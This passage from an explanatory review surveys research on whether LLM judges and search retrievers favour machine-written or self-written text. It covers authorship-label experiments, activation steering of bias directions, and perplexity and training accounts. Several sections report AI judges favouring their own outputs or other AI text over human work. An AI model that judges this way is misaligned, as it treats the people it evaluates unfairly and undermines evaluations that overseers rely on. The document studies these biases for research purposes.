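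They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, and took the majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. But both Llama 4 models were less lenient with their own failures than with those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. Żatuchin's literature review mentions a similarly mixed result by Yang and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it.

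### Newer judges and human writers

Most of these tests compare machine-written texts only with each other. The few recent tests that include human writing have conflicting results. For each one, it helps to check whether the model judge reverses people's ranking or keeps the same ranking with a larger or smaller gap.

In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people first, but a Qwen model judging overall usefulness gave human authors an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2 a score of 2490. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one, so GPT-5.2 would win practically every comparison. The Qwen model agreed moderately well with experts about whether a review covered the expected literature. It did worse on questions that require weighing an argument, where fluent but incorrect statements can pass for analysis.

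Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared 100 human papers from a machine learning conference with papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. In an updated version of the study, GPT-5.5 gave the machine-written papers higher scores, and so did two other recent models. Human reviewers did not share this preference. The two sets of papers differ in more than their prose, because the DeepSeek models predicted their experimental results without running any experiments. Li and colleagues capped the invented improvements at the size reported in the matching human paper, but invented results can still be tidier than real ones.

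*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarised texts from five collections, then ranked their summaries alongside a human summary of each text. A model's ranking did not count toward its own summary's score. The models ranked the human summary above any given model's in 70 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 66 to 90 percent for human raters. By Laurito and colleagues' definition, the models would have a slight bias against machine text, though they may just have been a little more consistent than the human raters.

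This doesn't prove that the bonus s is zero, because a clearly better human summary can win even if s is positive. But Liu and colleagues' setup probably helped the judges by having them rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately. Human summaries won clearly on the first two, while several models matched or slightly beat them on the other two. A judge that gives only an overall verdict may put more weight on coherence, and could then rank some machine summaries above the human ones without favoring machine authorship itself.

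Peer review shows how a difference in quality can look like favouritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews had AI help. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews rated human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference disappeared once the researchers took the papers' quality into account. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

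Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.2 points to every strong paper and 0.8 to every weak one, whoever wrote it. If 20 percent of human papers and 70 percent of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average bonuses are

- human papers: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32
- AI-assisted papers: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

AI-assisted papers gain 0.30 points more, although no review took their source into account. These reviewers have a low k and an s of zero in the earlier formula. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by AI compress the ratings even more. A study that uses such reviews without controlling for quality is therefore likely to find a bias in favour of whichever group is weaker.

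Changing only a text's style while keeping its content fixed avoids much of this problem. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six models reviewed 504 conference papers and versions of the same papers reworded to sound less confident. All six gave the less confident versions significantly lower scores. This penalty may affect human-written text more, since the human reviewers in Dugan and colleagues' data hedged with "seem" far more often than Llama did. If so, a model that marks down hedging would favour machine-written text whether or not the model internally represents who wrote it.

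## Does a judge's score change when it is told who wrote the text?

The score often changes, though usually by a small amount. In experiments, judges tend to score the same text slightly higher when it carries a person's name than when it carries a model's name. The effect varies with the task and the text, and it depends heavily on what else the label implies.

These experiments change only the label, so the quality of the text stays exactly the same. For a single text, and with a new term for the label, the earlier formula for a judge's preference becomes

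score = kq + s + ℓ

where ℓ is the effect of the label and, as before, kq is the judge's response to quality and s is any bonus for machine-written text. If a machine-written text gets 6.5 without a label and 6.2 with the label "AI", then kq and s were the same both times, so the label cost it 0.3 points. Nobody has to establish how good the text is, which was the main difficulty in comparing human with machine-written texts.

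The subtraction also removes s, so the result provides no direct evidence about inferred authorship. In this example, the 6.5 could already include a half-point bonus for machine-sounding wording.

### People's names and models' names

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 models judged passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of them, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Both people and models favoured whichever text had the human label, but the models did so more strongly. The same feature could count for or against a text, depending on its supposed author.

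In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found much smaller effects in newer judges. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing quality of four unpublished texts by Popov on a scale from 0 to 10. The filename was either "Document.md" or included the name Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Because a judge's scores for the same text vary from run to run, each judge rated every text 152 times under each filename.

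Popov compared the machine names with the average of "Sergey" and no name. By this measure, machine names lowered Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Argon's by 0.20, but raised Sonnet's by 0.12. That looks as if Sonnet prefers machine authors. However, Popov's other comparisons make it possible to calculate how each kind of name changed the score relative to the file without a name:

| Judge | "Sergey" | Machine names | Machine names minus "Sergey" |
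|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

On average, Sonnet gave the file the same score whether it carried a machine name or "Sergey", and a lower score when it had no name. In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by models from the same three developers. All three judges, including Sonnet, scored texts with machine names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with human names.

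These averages combine very different effects on different texts. Labeling a file with Claude's name instead of a rival's lowered Sonnet's score for a book excerpt by 0.56 points but raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. In the second experiment, preferences that held across texts accounted for only 18 percent of the variance in Sonnet's label effects, compared with about 63 percent for the other two judges. How a judge receives the text may also matter. In an informal check with the exam answer, Claude's name raised Sonnet's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Sonnet opened the text as an uploaded file in a different software environment.

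Authorship labels can also change models' scores less than people's. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Comments were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, or had no label.

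People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 without a label, so they were too lenient toward human authors rather than hard on AI. For comments without a fallacy, the label made little difference. The models' ratings varied slightly with the label overall, but no two labels differed significantly. Labels may still have affected the models, because an effect the size of Popov's would be only about 0.05 points on this scale and easy to miss.

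### What else a label implies

Judges can give different scores under two labels that both name a machine. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections on a 7-point scale, with each selection labelled "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false. The ingredients were ready-made sentences, so the models couldn't recognise their own prose.

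A selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own" than when labelled "another language model", and which model had actually chosen it made no significant difference. Dislike of machine authors can't explain this, because both labels name a machine. Compared with unlabelled scores, "your own" added about 0.15 points on average and "another language model" subtracted about 0.28. All ten judges showed a gap, but it arose in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for selections labelled as its own without lowering the others, while GPT-5.5 lowered scores for selections labelled as another model's without raising those labelled as its own.

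With research proposals, the gap in overall scores was 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. Judges gave proposals labelled as their own higher marks for novelty but lower ones for feasibility, so the label didn't raise scores across the board. Chae and colleagues didn't include a human label, so their experiment can't show how the "another language model" label would compare with a human one.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found a slight effect in the opposite direction. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each rated their agreement with 4,800 machine-written statements on social and political topics under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings in total. Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt named that model as the author, while o3-mini agreed slightly more.

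The label "a person from China" had a larger effect. It lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international relations. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwanese independence was 85 percent when the source was "a person" and zero when it was "a person from China". Its reasoning assumed that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle, so the label changed which opinion it treated as appropriate for the author. This is a serious bias, but agreement isn't the same as quality, and the result is little evidence of how models judge text labelled as machine written.

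Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, separated several degrees of AI involvement. They used 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that requires authors to describe their use of AI, and replaced only that description. Six AI reviewers rated the papers from 0 to 10:

- **Help with writing, code or research.** No reviewer's ratings differed significantly from those for papers that reported no use of AI. The average differences were between −0.07 and +0.13 points.
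- **An AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step.** Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. When asked for a rating alone, Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.19.
- **AI that did all the work.** All six gave lower ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. The largest drop came from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating. When it wrote a review first, it took off just 0.51 points.

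The reviewers didn't object to every mention of AI. They may have been responding to a lack of human checking, since the last description is the only one reporting AI use that omits a sentence in which the authors take responsibility. Leysen and colleagues regard any penalty as a bias, because the papers were identical and the reviewers checked neither code nor data. That is a little too strict, because errors in an experiment may not be visible in the paper, so a reviewer could have reason to trust unsupervised work less. Popov's judges had no such reason, because they rated only the quality of the writing and were given all of it.

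A small penalty can still affect decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4 percent of papers a single AI reviewer rates highest. When one accepted paper disclosed the use of an agent and was reviewed again, Sonnet's ratings led to its rejection 18 percentage points more often than a second review without the disclosure. The effect also depends on how the rating is computed. With Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible rating, disclosure raised the rejection rate by 13 points when the researchers used the most likely rating, but by 77 points when they used the probability-weighted average. The average can take many more values, so even small shifts changed the ranking.

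*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) separates the effect of naming a source from the effect of what the source claims. A note that named a source but made no claim affected a judge about as much as a meaningless note of the same length. A note that asserted a finding affected the judge much more, especially when it attributed the finding to an expert. This suggests that telling a judge a text was "written by AI" should have little effect unless the judge already associates AI with poor work.

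### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different scales, so this table gives each shift as a percentage of the scale's full range. Positive values mean that the first label led to a higher rating:

| Study | What the raters judged | Labels compared | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Story ingredients | Own vs another model | +7.2 |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | Own vs another model | +2.2 |
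| Popov | Machine-written texts | Machine vs human name | −1.1 to −1.3 |
| Germani and Spitale | Agreement (DeepSeek only) | Person from China vs none | −6.2 |
| Leysen and colleagues | Papers | AI assistance vs no AI | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Leysen and colleagues | Papers | AI did everything vs no AI | −2.2 to −41.2 |
| Nahar and colleagues | Fallacies (people only) | AI vs human | −20.5 |

The task probably explains part of the disagreement. Judgments of literary style or story ideas have no right answer, so a label can influence them more. Whether a comment contains a fallacy doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the models Nahar and colleagues tested on fallacies were fairly stable. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because labels strongly affected people judging the same fallacies.

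The measured effect of an AI label also depends on the baseline. In Popov's first experiment, an unnamed file scored lower than one with a human name, so an AI label does better in a comparison with no name than with a human name. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) in which judges preferred experts to other humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources. A study that compares "AI" only with "unknown" could therefore show no penalty for the AI label, or even a bonus, although the judges prefer human authors.

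When a judge is told that a particular model wrote the text, that model's reputation can also affect the score. Leysen and colleagues report that, in work by Saraf and colleagues (2025), Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them, whichever model had written the text. An average effect close to zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out, as with Sonnet's scores for Popov's texts. No study has varied all these factors together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

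### Seven kinds of cue

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of such cues in the judge's activations. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, each answered by one of six models. For each of seven kinds of cue, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average scores Llama 3.1 8B gave, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its average without a cue was 5.84.

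| Cue | Favourable version | Score | Unfavourable version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "GPT-4:" | 5.85 | "GPT-2:" | 5.46 |
| Other reviewers | Most liked it | 5.38 | Most disliked it | 4.28 |
| Citations | Reference added | 5.86 | "Citation needed" | 5.05 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | 6.61 | Raw AI output, not reviewed by a human | 5.27 |
| Author's identity | LGBTQ+ advocate | 5.65 | Known extremist | 4.90 |
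| Length | Slightly longer | 6.00 | Slightly shorter | 5.24 |
| Tone | Scholarly | 6.01 | Emotional | 5.77 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score each judge gave, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 points for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues mostly had little effect, though praise from other reviewers lowered Llama's scores.

The label "GPT-4:" left the score almost unchanged, while "GPT-2:", the name of a much weaker model, lowered it by 0.38 points. Both labels name a machine, so Llama seems to have reacted to the model's reputation. The note about raw AI output lowered the score more, by 0.57 points, but it also included a statement that no human had reviewed the answer.

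Human raters saw no difference in quality when Xu and colleagues added four of these kinds of cue, including the one about revision. But the raters compared the two versions of an answer directly and could see that the content was the same, whereas the judges scored one version at a time. The published prompts have a place for the answer but none for the question. If the judges saw only the answer, they had little else to base a score on, and the cues may have affected them more than they would in ordinary grading.

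### Finding and steering the bias directions

Xu and colleagues examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, and ran the steering experiments on Llama. They estimated a direction for each cue as follows:

1. At every layer, record the activation at the last position before the score, for the same answer with and without the cue.
2. Keep only the pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction.
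3. Subtract the activations without the cue from those with it. Summarise the differences by their mean, their geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) or their main direction of variation.
4. As an alternative to step 3, fit one of three linear classifiers to separate ordinary activations from the cued ones that lie furthest from them.
5. Scale the resulting direction to length 1.

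At layer 25 of Llama, methods of the same type gave nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.91, but the cosines between the two types were only 0.55 to 0.65. A single direction is also a simplification, because the main one accounted for 39 to 47 percent of the variance in the differences and the first five together accounted for 84 to 89 percent.

Adding the direction to the activations for clean answers should create the bias, and subtracting it from those for cued answers should undo it. Xu and colleagues searched for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping at least 93 percent of the outputs valid scores. Steering also had to preserve the original ranking of the answers at least as well as a comparable change to the text did. When they added the direction, the comparable change was adding the cue, and when they subtracted it, the change was having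 a model rewrite the answer neutrally.

They measured the effect by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into another. These are the results for the three unfavourable cues on which they tested steering in both directions:

| Cue | Shift from the cue itself | Shift from steering | Shift from random directions | Undone by reverse steering |
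|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Raw AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the cue did, so it exaggerated the bias. Across the six cues tested this way, the shift from steering was roughly 6 to 11 times the average shift from random directions of the same strength at the same layer. A general disturbance of the network therefore can't explain the result.

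Xu and colleagues also replaced each cue's direction with those of other cues. The other cues' directions moved scores less than half as far as the cue's own direction, but about three to four and a half times as far as random directions. The cues' directions must therefore share a component, and each must also have a part specific to its cue.

Reverse steering still undid 45 to 54 percent of the shift on examples that the researchers had not used to estimate the direction. But the Wasserstein distance compares only the distributions of scores, and reverse steering can restore the distribution while leaving individual answers with the wrong scores. For example, if four answers originally scored 8, 6, 5 and 3 and score 6, 8, 3 and 5 after reverse steering, the distribution is restored, but the rank correlation with the original scores is only 0.6.

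In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation after reverse steering was 0.67 for the cue about other reviewers and just over 0.8 for the other two cues. When they required a correlation of at least 0.85, reverse steering undid only 38 to 45 percent of the shift. If the added note is easy to find, deleting it would restore the original input exactly.

A cue can also be detectable in a judge's activations without changing the score. A classifier using the activations detected whether an answer had an unfavourable cue with an AUC of 0.97. Predicting whether the score would fall was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks.

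### Sufficient, but perhaps not the usual route

Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are *sufficient* to move scores, not that a judge normally uses them when it reads a cue. The distinction matters because they estimated the directions at the position that produces the score, from cases in which the score had changed by at least 2 points. Some of the effect may follow from this choice, as in Laubrock's steering experiment. A direction estimated from falling scores probably includes a general tendency toward lower scores, which might be what the different cues' directions have in common. One could check this by taking the direction from good to bad answers without any cues and measuring how much of the effect it reproduces.

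Xu and colleagues also did not steer along directions for "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:". The closest cue to authorship that they steered was the note about raw AI output, so their experiment can't distinguish a response to AI authorship from a response to missing human review.

Researchers would have to trace a label's effect through the network to find how it usually changes the score. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did this for misleading hints in multiple-choice tests, including a fake earlier answer attributed to the model itself. In most of the models they tested, four kinds of hint worked largely through the same few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and these heads existed before post-training. Nobody has yet shown whether an authorship label on a text to be graded works through the same heads.

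## Does inferred authorship drive the judge's preference?

No study has shown that inferred authorship drives the judge's preference. When researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries, the models also came to prefer them more, but the training may have changed both recognition and preference without one causing the other. Predictability explains part of the preference in some older judges. In search systems, the preference seems to come more from features they learned to reward in training. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove the authorship signal from a judge's activations while it scores texts, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

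### Four routes from text to score

In the example at the start, a model gave a person's chapter summary seven points and the machine's summary eight. The extra point could have arisen in four ways, and each predicts something different about which edits would change the score:

- **Quality.** The machine's summary is better. Correcting an error in the human summary would raise its score, and edits that leave quality alone would do nothing.
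- **Predictability.** The judge rewards text that it finds easy to predict. Equally good but rarer wording would lower the score, whoever wrote the text.
- **Liked traits.** The judge rewards certain features of style, such as headings or a confident tone. Adding them would help a human summary as much as a machine's.
- **Recognition.** The judge represents that a machine, or the judge itself, wrote the text, and this raises the score. Changing a cue that gives away the author would matter even if the judge had no other reason to care about it.

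In the earlier formula for a judge's score, quality is the term kq, and the other three routes are possible sources of the bonus s.

Most real edits act through several routes at once. Replacing "delve into" with "look at" makes a sentence less formal, changes its perplexity and removes a sign of machine authorship. A trait such as formality can also affect the judge's preference both directly and as evidence of who wrote the text. Laubrock's corpora suggest a way to separate these two effects, because the machine-written texts are more formal than the human ones in the textbook summaries but less formal in the news. A judge that prefers formal text would favour the machine's summaries and the human-written news articles, whereas a judge that recognises and prefers machine writing would favour the machine's texts in both corpora.

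### Training models to recognise themselves

The recognition account goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that include human summaries. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. A model's self-preference and self-recognition scores are the average probabilities it gave to its own summary, with each pair shown in both orders.

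GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its summaries only from human ones, so its "self-recognition" may just be recognition of machine writing. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify which of two summaries was their own. Training on 500 articles made both models more than 90 percent accurate. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition across the training runs, some of which raised self-recognition and some of which lowered it. This also held when the researchers trained on one news dataset and tested on the other.

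The link is less consistent for individual pairs. On XSUM, the rank correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after training on 500 articles. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

To check whether fine-tuning in general had caused the pattern, the researchers also trained the models on unrelated tasks. They learned to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These control models fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their account, but the result can also count against that account. If training a model to compare vowel counts changes both scores together, the cause may be something other than its ability to recognize its own writing, such as how decisively it chooses between two summaries.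 The model that always answers "1" is even less informative, because averaging over both orders of the summaries gives it 0.5 on both questions.

The fine-tuned models had been trained to choose their own summary from a pair. They may also have kept doing this when asked to choose the better summary. That would produce a strong correlation in the fine-tuned models, but we would learn little from it about ordinary judges.

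The influence could also run the other way, with a model claiming a summary as its own because it prefers it. The close relation that St. Amand and colleagues found between answers about preference and authorship would fit this. Panickssery and colleagues ruled out a narrower version, in which training had made the models write better summaries. On average, judges chose the newly trained models' summaries over the original models' only 46 percent of the time.

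The study also did not include human ratings of quality. As indirect evidence of favouritism, the researchers note that the self-preference scores of two models judging each other's summaries add up to more than 1, so in some pairs of summaries each model must prefer its own. But the sum can also exceed 1 when neither model favours itself, if one is a worse judge. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summaries over Llama 2's 90 percent of the time because they are better, while Llama 2 chooses mostly by position and picks its own 40 percent of the time. The scores then add up to 1.3. Llama 2 did reverse its preference in 89 percent of pairs when the order changed.

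Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments can't fully validate the causal claim, and that doing so would take mechanistic tools that did not yet exist for language models. They also tested the effect of stated, rather than inferred, authorship by changing the labels on the summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured whichever XSUM summary carried their own name, but there was no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or in Llama 2.

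Later results are mixed. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they scored one at a time. Models also recognise their own output better in pairs, which fits the idea that recognition drives self-preference, but a forced choice can also turn a tiny difference in score into a win. In the same study, self-preference was larger where judges recognised their own output. It also remained among outputs with similarly low perplexity, which is some evidence that predictability does not fully explain it.

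Other findings weaken the recognition account. Roytburg and colleagues attributed most measured self-preference to judges' general errors, and the models in *Know Thyself?* mostly failed to recognise their own texts. The routes may also overlap, since G. found that steering a model along directions for entropy and surprise changes whether it claims a text as its own.

### How much does predictability explain?

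Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they find it easy to predict. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared replies by two models. Eight of those models served as judges. The study measures self-preference as

bias = P(judge agrees | people prefer its reply) − P(judge agrees | people prefer the other)

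GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 percent of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's reply and in 42.5 percent of the pairs where they preferred the other reply. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52. The other judges had lower bias values, three of them slightly negative.

This measure probably exaggerates the bias of a strong model, because people's votes contain errors. Suppose GPT-4's reply is really better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose the worse reply 10 percent of the time. They then vote for GPT-4 in 82 pairs and against it in 18, and in 9 of those 18 its reply was better. A perfect judge would agree with 81 of the 82 votes and 9 of the 18, so its measured bias would be 0.49 even though it showed no favouritism. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4's reply in 88 percent of the pairs.

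The analysis of perplexity doesn't depend on this measure. For each pair, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in log perplexity between the two replies under the judge's own model. They grouped the pairs by that difference and compared how often judges and people chose each reply. Most judges favoured the more predictable reply, and four of six did so more strongly than people.

They then separated pairs that included the judge's own reply from pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own replies about as often as they chose other models' replies. If recognizing their own replies had added to the effect of perplexity, these judges should have chosen them more often.

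That is reasonably good evidence about these four judges, but they were small models from 2023 that may have been unable to recognise their own writing. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. Since models wrote all the replies, a general preference for machine writing would not show up in the comparison.

Predictability also leaves much of the judge's preference unexplained in later studies. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that the preferences of one judge, M-Prometheus 14B, correlated with differences in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so these differences explain at most 16 percent of the variance. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

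The story ingredients that Chae and colleagues used allow a test of familiarity without differences in wording. Each model tends to make characteristic selections, so its own should be the most familiar to it. But self-preference was not significant once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness. However, familiarity with a combination of ingredients may be much weaker than familiarity with a way of writing.

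### Trying to change predictability alone

If post-training makes models write more predictably, it might also make them prefer predictable text as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. Models from each training stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The analysis fitted

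p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability that the judge chooses a story as the better one, and surprise is the logarithm of perplexity. A negative b means that the judge prefers predictable stories.

Post-training changed the writing but hardly changed the judges. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's stories were 9 percent less surprising per token and Zephyr's were 25 percent less surprising, as measured by a base model from the other family. Among the judges, b went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final model for OLMo 2, and from 0.024 to 0.076 for Zephyr, which is a shift away from predictable stories. The two stories in a pair read by the OLMo 2 judges differed in surprise by 0.40 on average, so even the final judge's preference for the more predictable story amounts to less than 3 percentage points.

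The two stories in each pair came from different training stages, so they differed in more than predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tried to make pairs from a single model that differed in predictability and nothing else. They used three methods, and rated a few pairs from two of them for coherence, from 1 to 5, without knowing which story was which:

| How they made a story less predictable | Change in surprise | Ratings of these stories | Ratings of their partners |
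|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for an improbable story | −0.03 | not rated | not rated |
| Sampled at a higher temperature | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Picked out unusual ordinary stories | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking had no clear effect, and the other two methods produced some stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a river on a map "hasn't existed for centuries", but a paragraph later someone must have erased it. The two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a judge with the same preference might just be recognizing better writing. They decided not to run any judges on these pairs. The pairs show why a correlation between perplexity and scores is hard to interpret, but eight pairs from one small model can't show that the task is impossible.

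### Search systems and the "perplexity trap"

The most detailed evidence for predictability as the explanation comes from search. A *dense retriever* turns a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite human documents at different temperatures. At lower temperatures the rewrites had lower perplexity and got higher relevance scores. For a retriever called ANCE, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. Because the same model wrote all the rewrites, their source can't explain the trend. But these are correlations between averages for each temperature, and people checked the quality of only 20 texts per temperature and dataset.

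Wang and colleagues summarise their explanation in a causal graph. The source of a document affects its perplexity, and perplexity affects the retriever's score. The document's meaning affects perplexity too, and it affects the score through true relevance. A simple regression of scores on perplexity would therefore mix the effect of perplexity with that of meaning. To avoid this, they use a two-stage regression with the source, S, as an *instrument*, a variable that shifts perplexity but is unrelated to meaning:

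1. perplexity = β₁S + remainder
2. score = β₂ × (perplexity predicted from S) + remainder

There are only two sources, human and machine, so the second coefficient comes down to a ratio:

β₂ = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

Suppose machine-written documents have an average score of 0.80 and a perplexity of 12, and human-written ones a score of 0.74 and a perplexity of 20. Then β₂ = 0.06 / (−8) = −0.0075. In the real data, β₂ was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and significantly so in 10.

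This would show that perplexity causes the bias only if the source affects the score through perplexity alone. Wang and colleagues assume that it does, but under the rival accounts the source affects the score in other ways. If the retriever favoured the machine's more specific vocabulary, or favoured text it recognised as machine-written, the ratio in the example would still be −0.0075. The regression measures the size of the bias in units of perplexity but can't identify its cause.

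The same problem affects their correction method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction, which subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

corrected score = score − β₂ × perplexity

In the example, the average human document now gets 0.74 + 0.15 = 0.89 and the average machine-written one gets 0.80 + 0.09 = 0.89. The averages have to match on the data that supplied β₂, whatever caused the bias. The more informative test is on new data. Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ from 128 examples from one collection, DL19, and applied it to others. These are some of the results, where a negative bias favours machine-written documents and ranking quality is on a scale from 0 to 100:

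| Retriever and test data | Bias before | Bias after | Ranking quality before | Ranking quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DL19 | −23.7 | 5.9 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| BERT, medical articles | −39.6 | −18.4 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| ANCE, medical articles | −33.6 | −1.9 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| ANCE, scientific papers | −1.6 | 26.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

The correction usually lowered ranking quality by less than two points, but it lowered BERT's by nearly eight on the medical articles. On the scientific papers, ANCE had almost no bias before the correction, which gave it a strong bias in favour of human text. If perplexity caused the bias in the same way everywhere, one would expect the correction to have more even effects.

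Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the effect. They prove, under several simplifying assumptions, that the gradient of the retrieval loss with respect to a document's vectors is a positive multiple of the gradient of the word-prediction loss. Under these assumptions, a change that makes a document easier to predict also raises its estimated relevance. They therefore regard the bias as inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models.

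### Training data as the cause

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* challenges this by comparing retrievers before and after supervised training. The documents were scientific abstracts (SciFact) and Wikipedia passages (NQ320K), each with a rewrite by Llama 2. The table shows the bias of one retriever, Contriever, in the top-ranked result. Positive values favour human text:

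| Training of Contriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised only | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Then MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with relevant passages | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Then human passages from the test collection | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Then Llama 2's rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The preference changed direction even though the test documents, and so their perplexity under any outside model, stayed the same. Low perplexity alone therefore can't make a retriever prefer a text. If perplexity matters at all, training determines whether the retriever favors low-perplexity text.

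The study also measured perplexity using the retriever itself, by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to the trained retriever. If predictability drove the scores, the more predictable of two versions should usually score higher. It did in roughly half the pairs, and in only 42.2 percent with unsupervised Contriever on SciFact. This perplexity measure may be noisy, since nobody had trained that layer to work with the altered retriever, but the reversals in the table don't depend on the measure.

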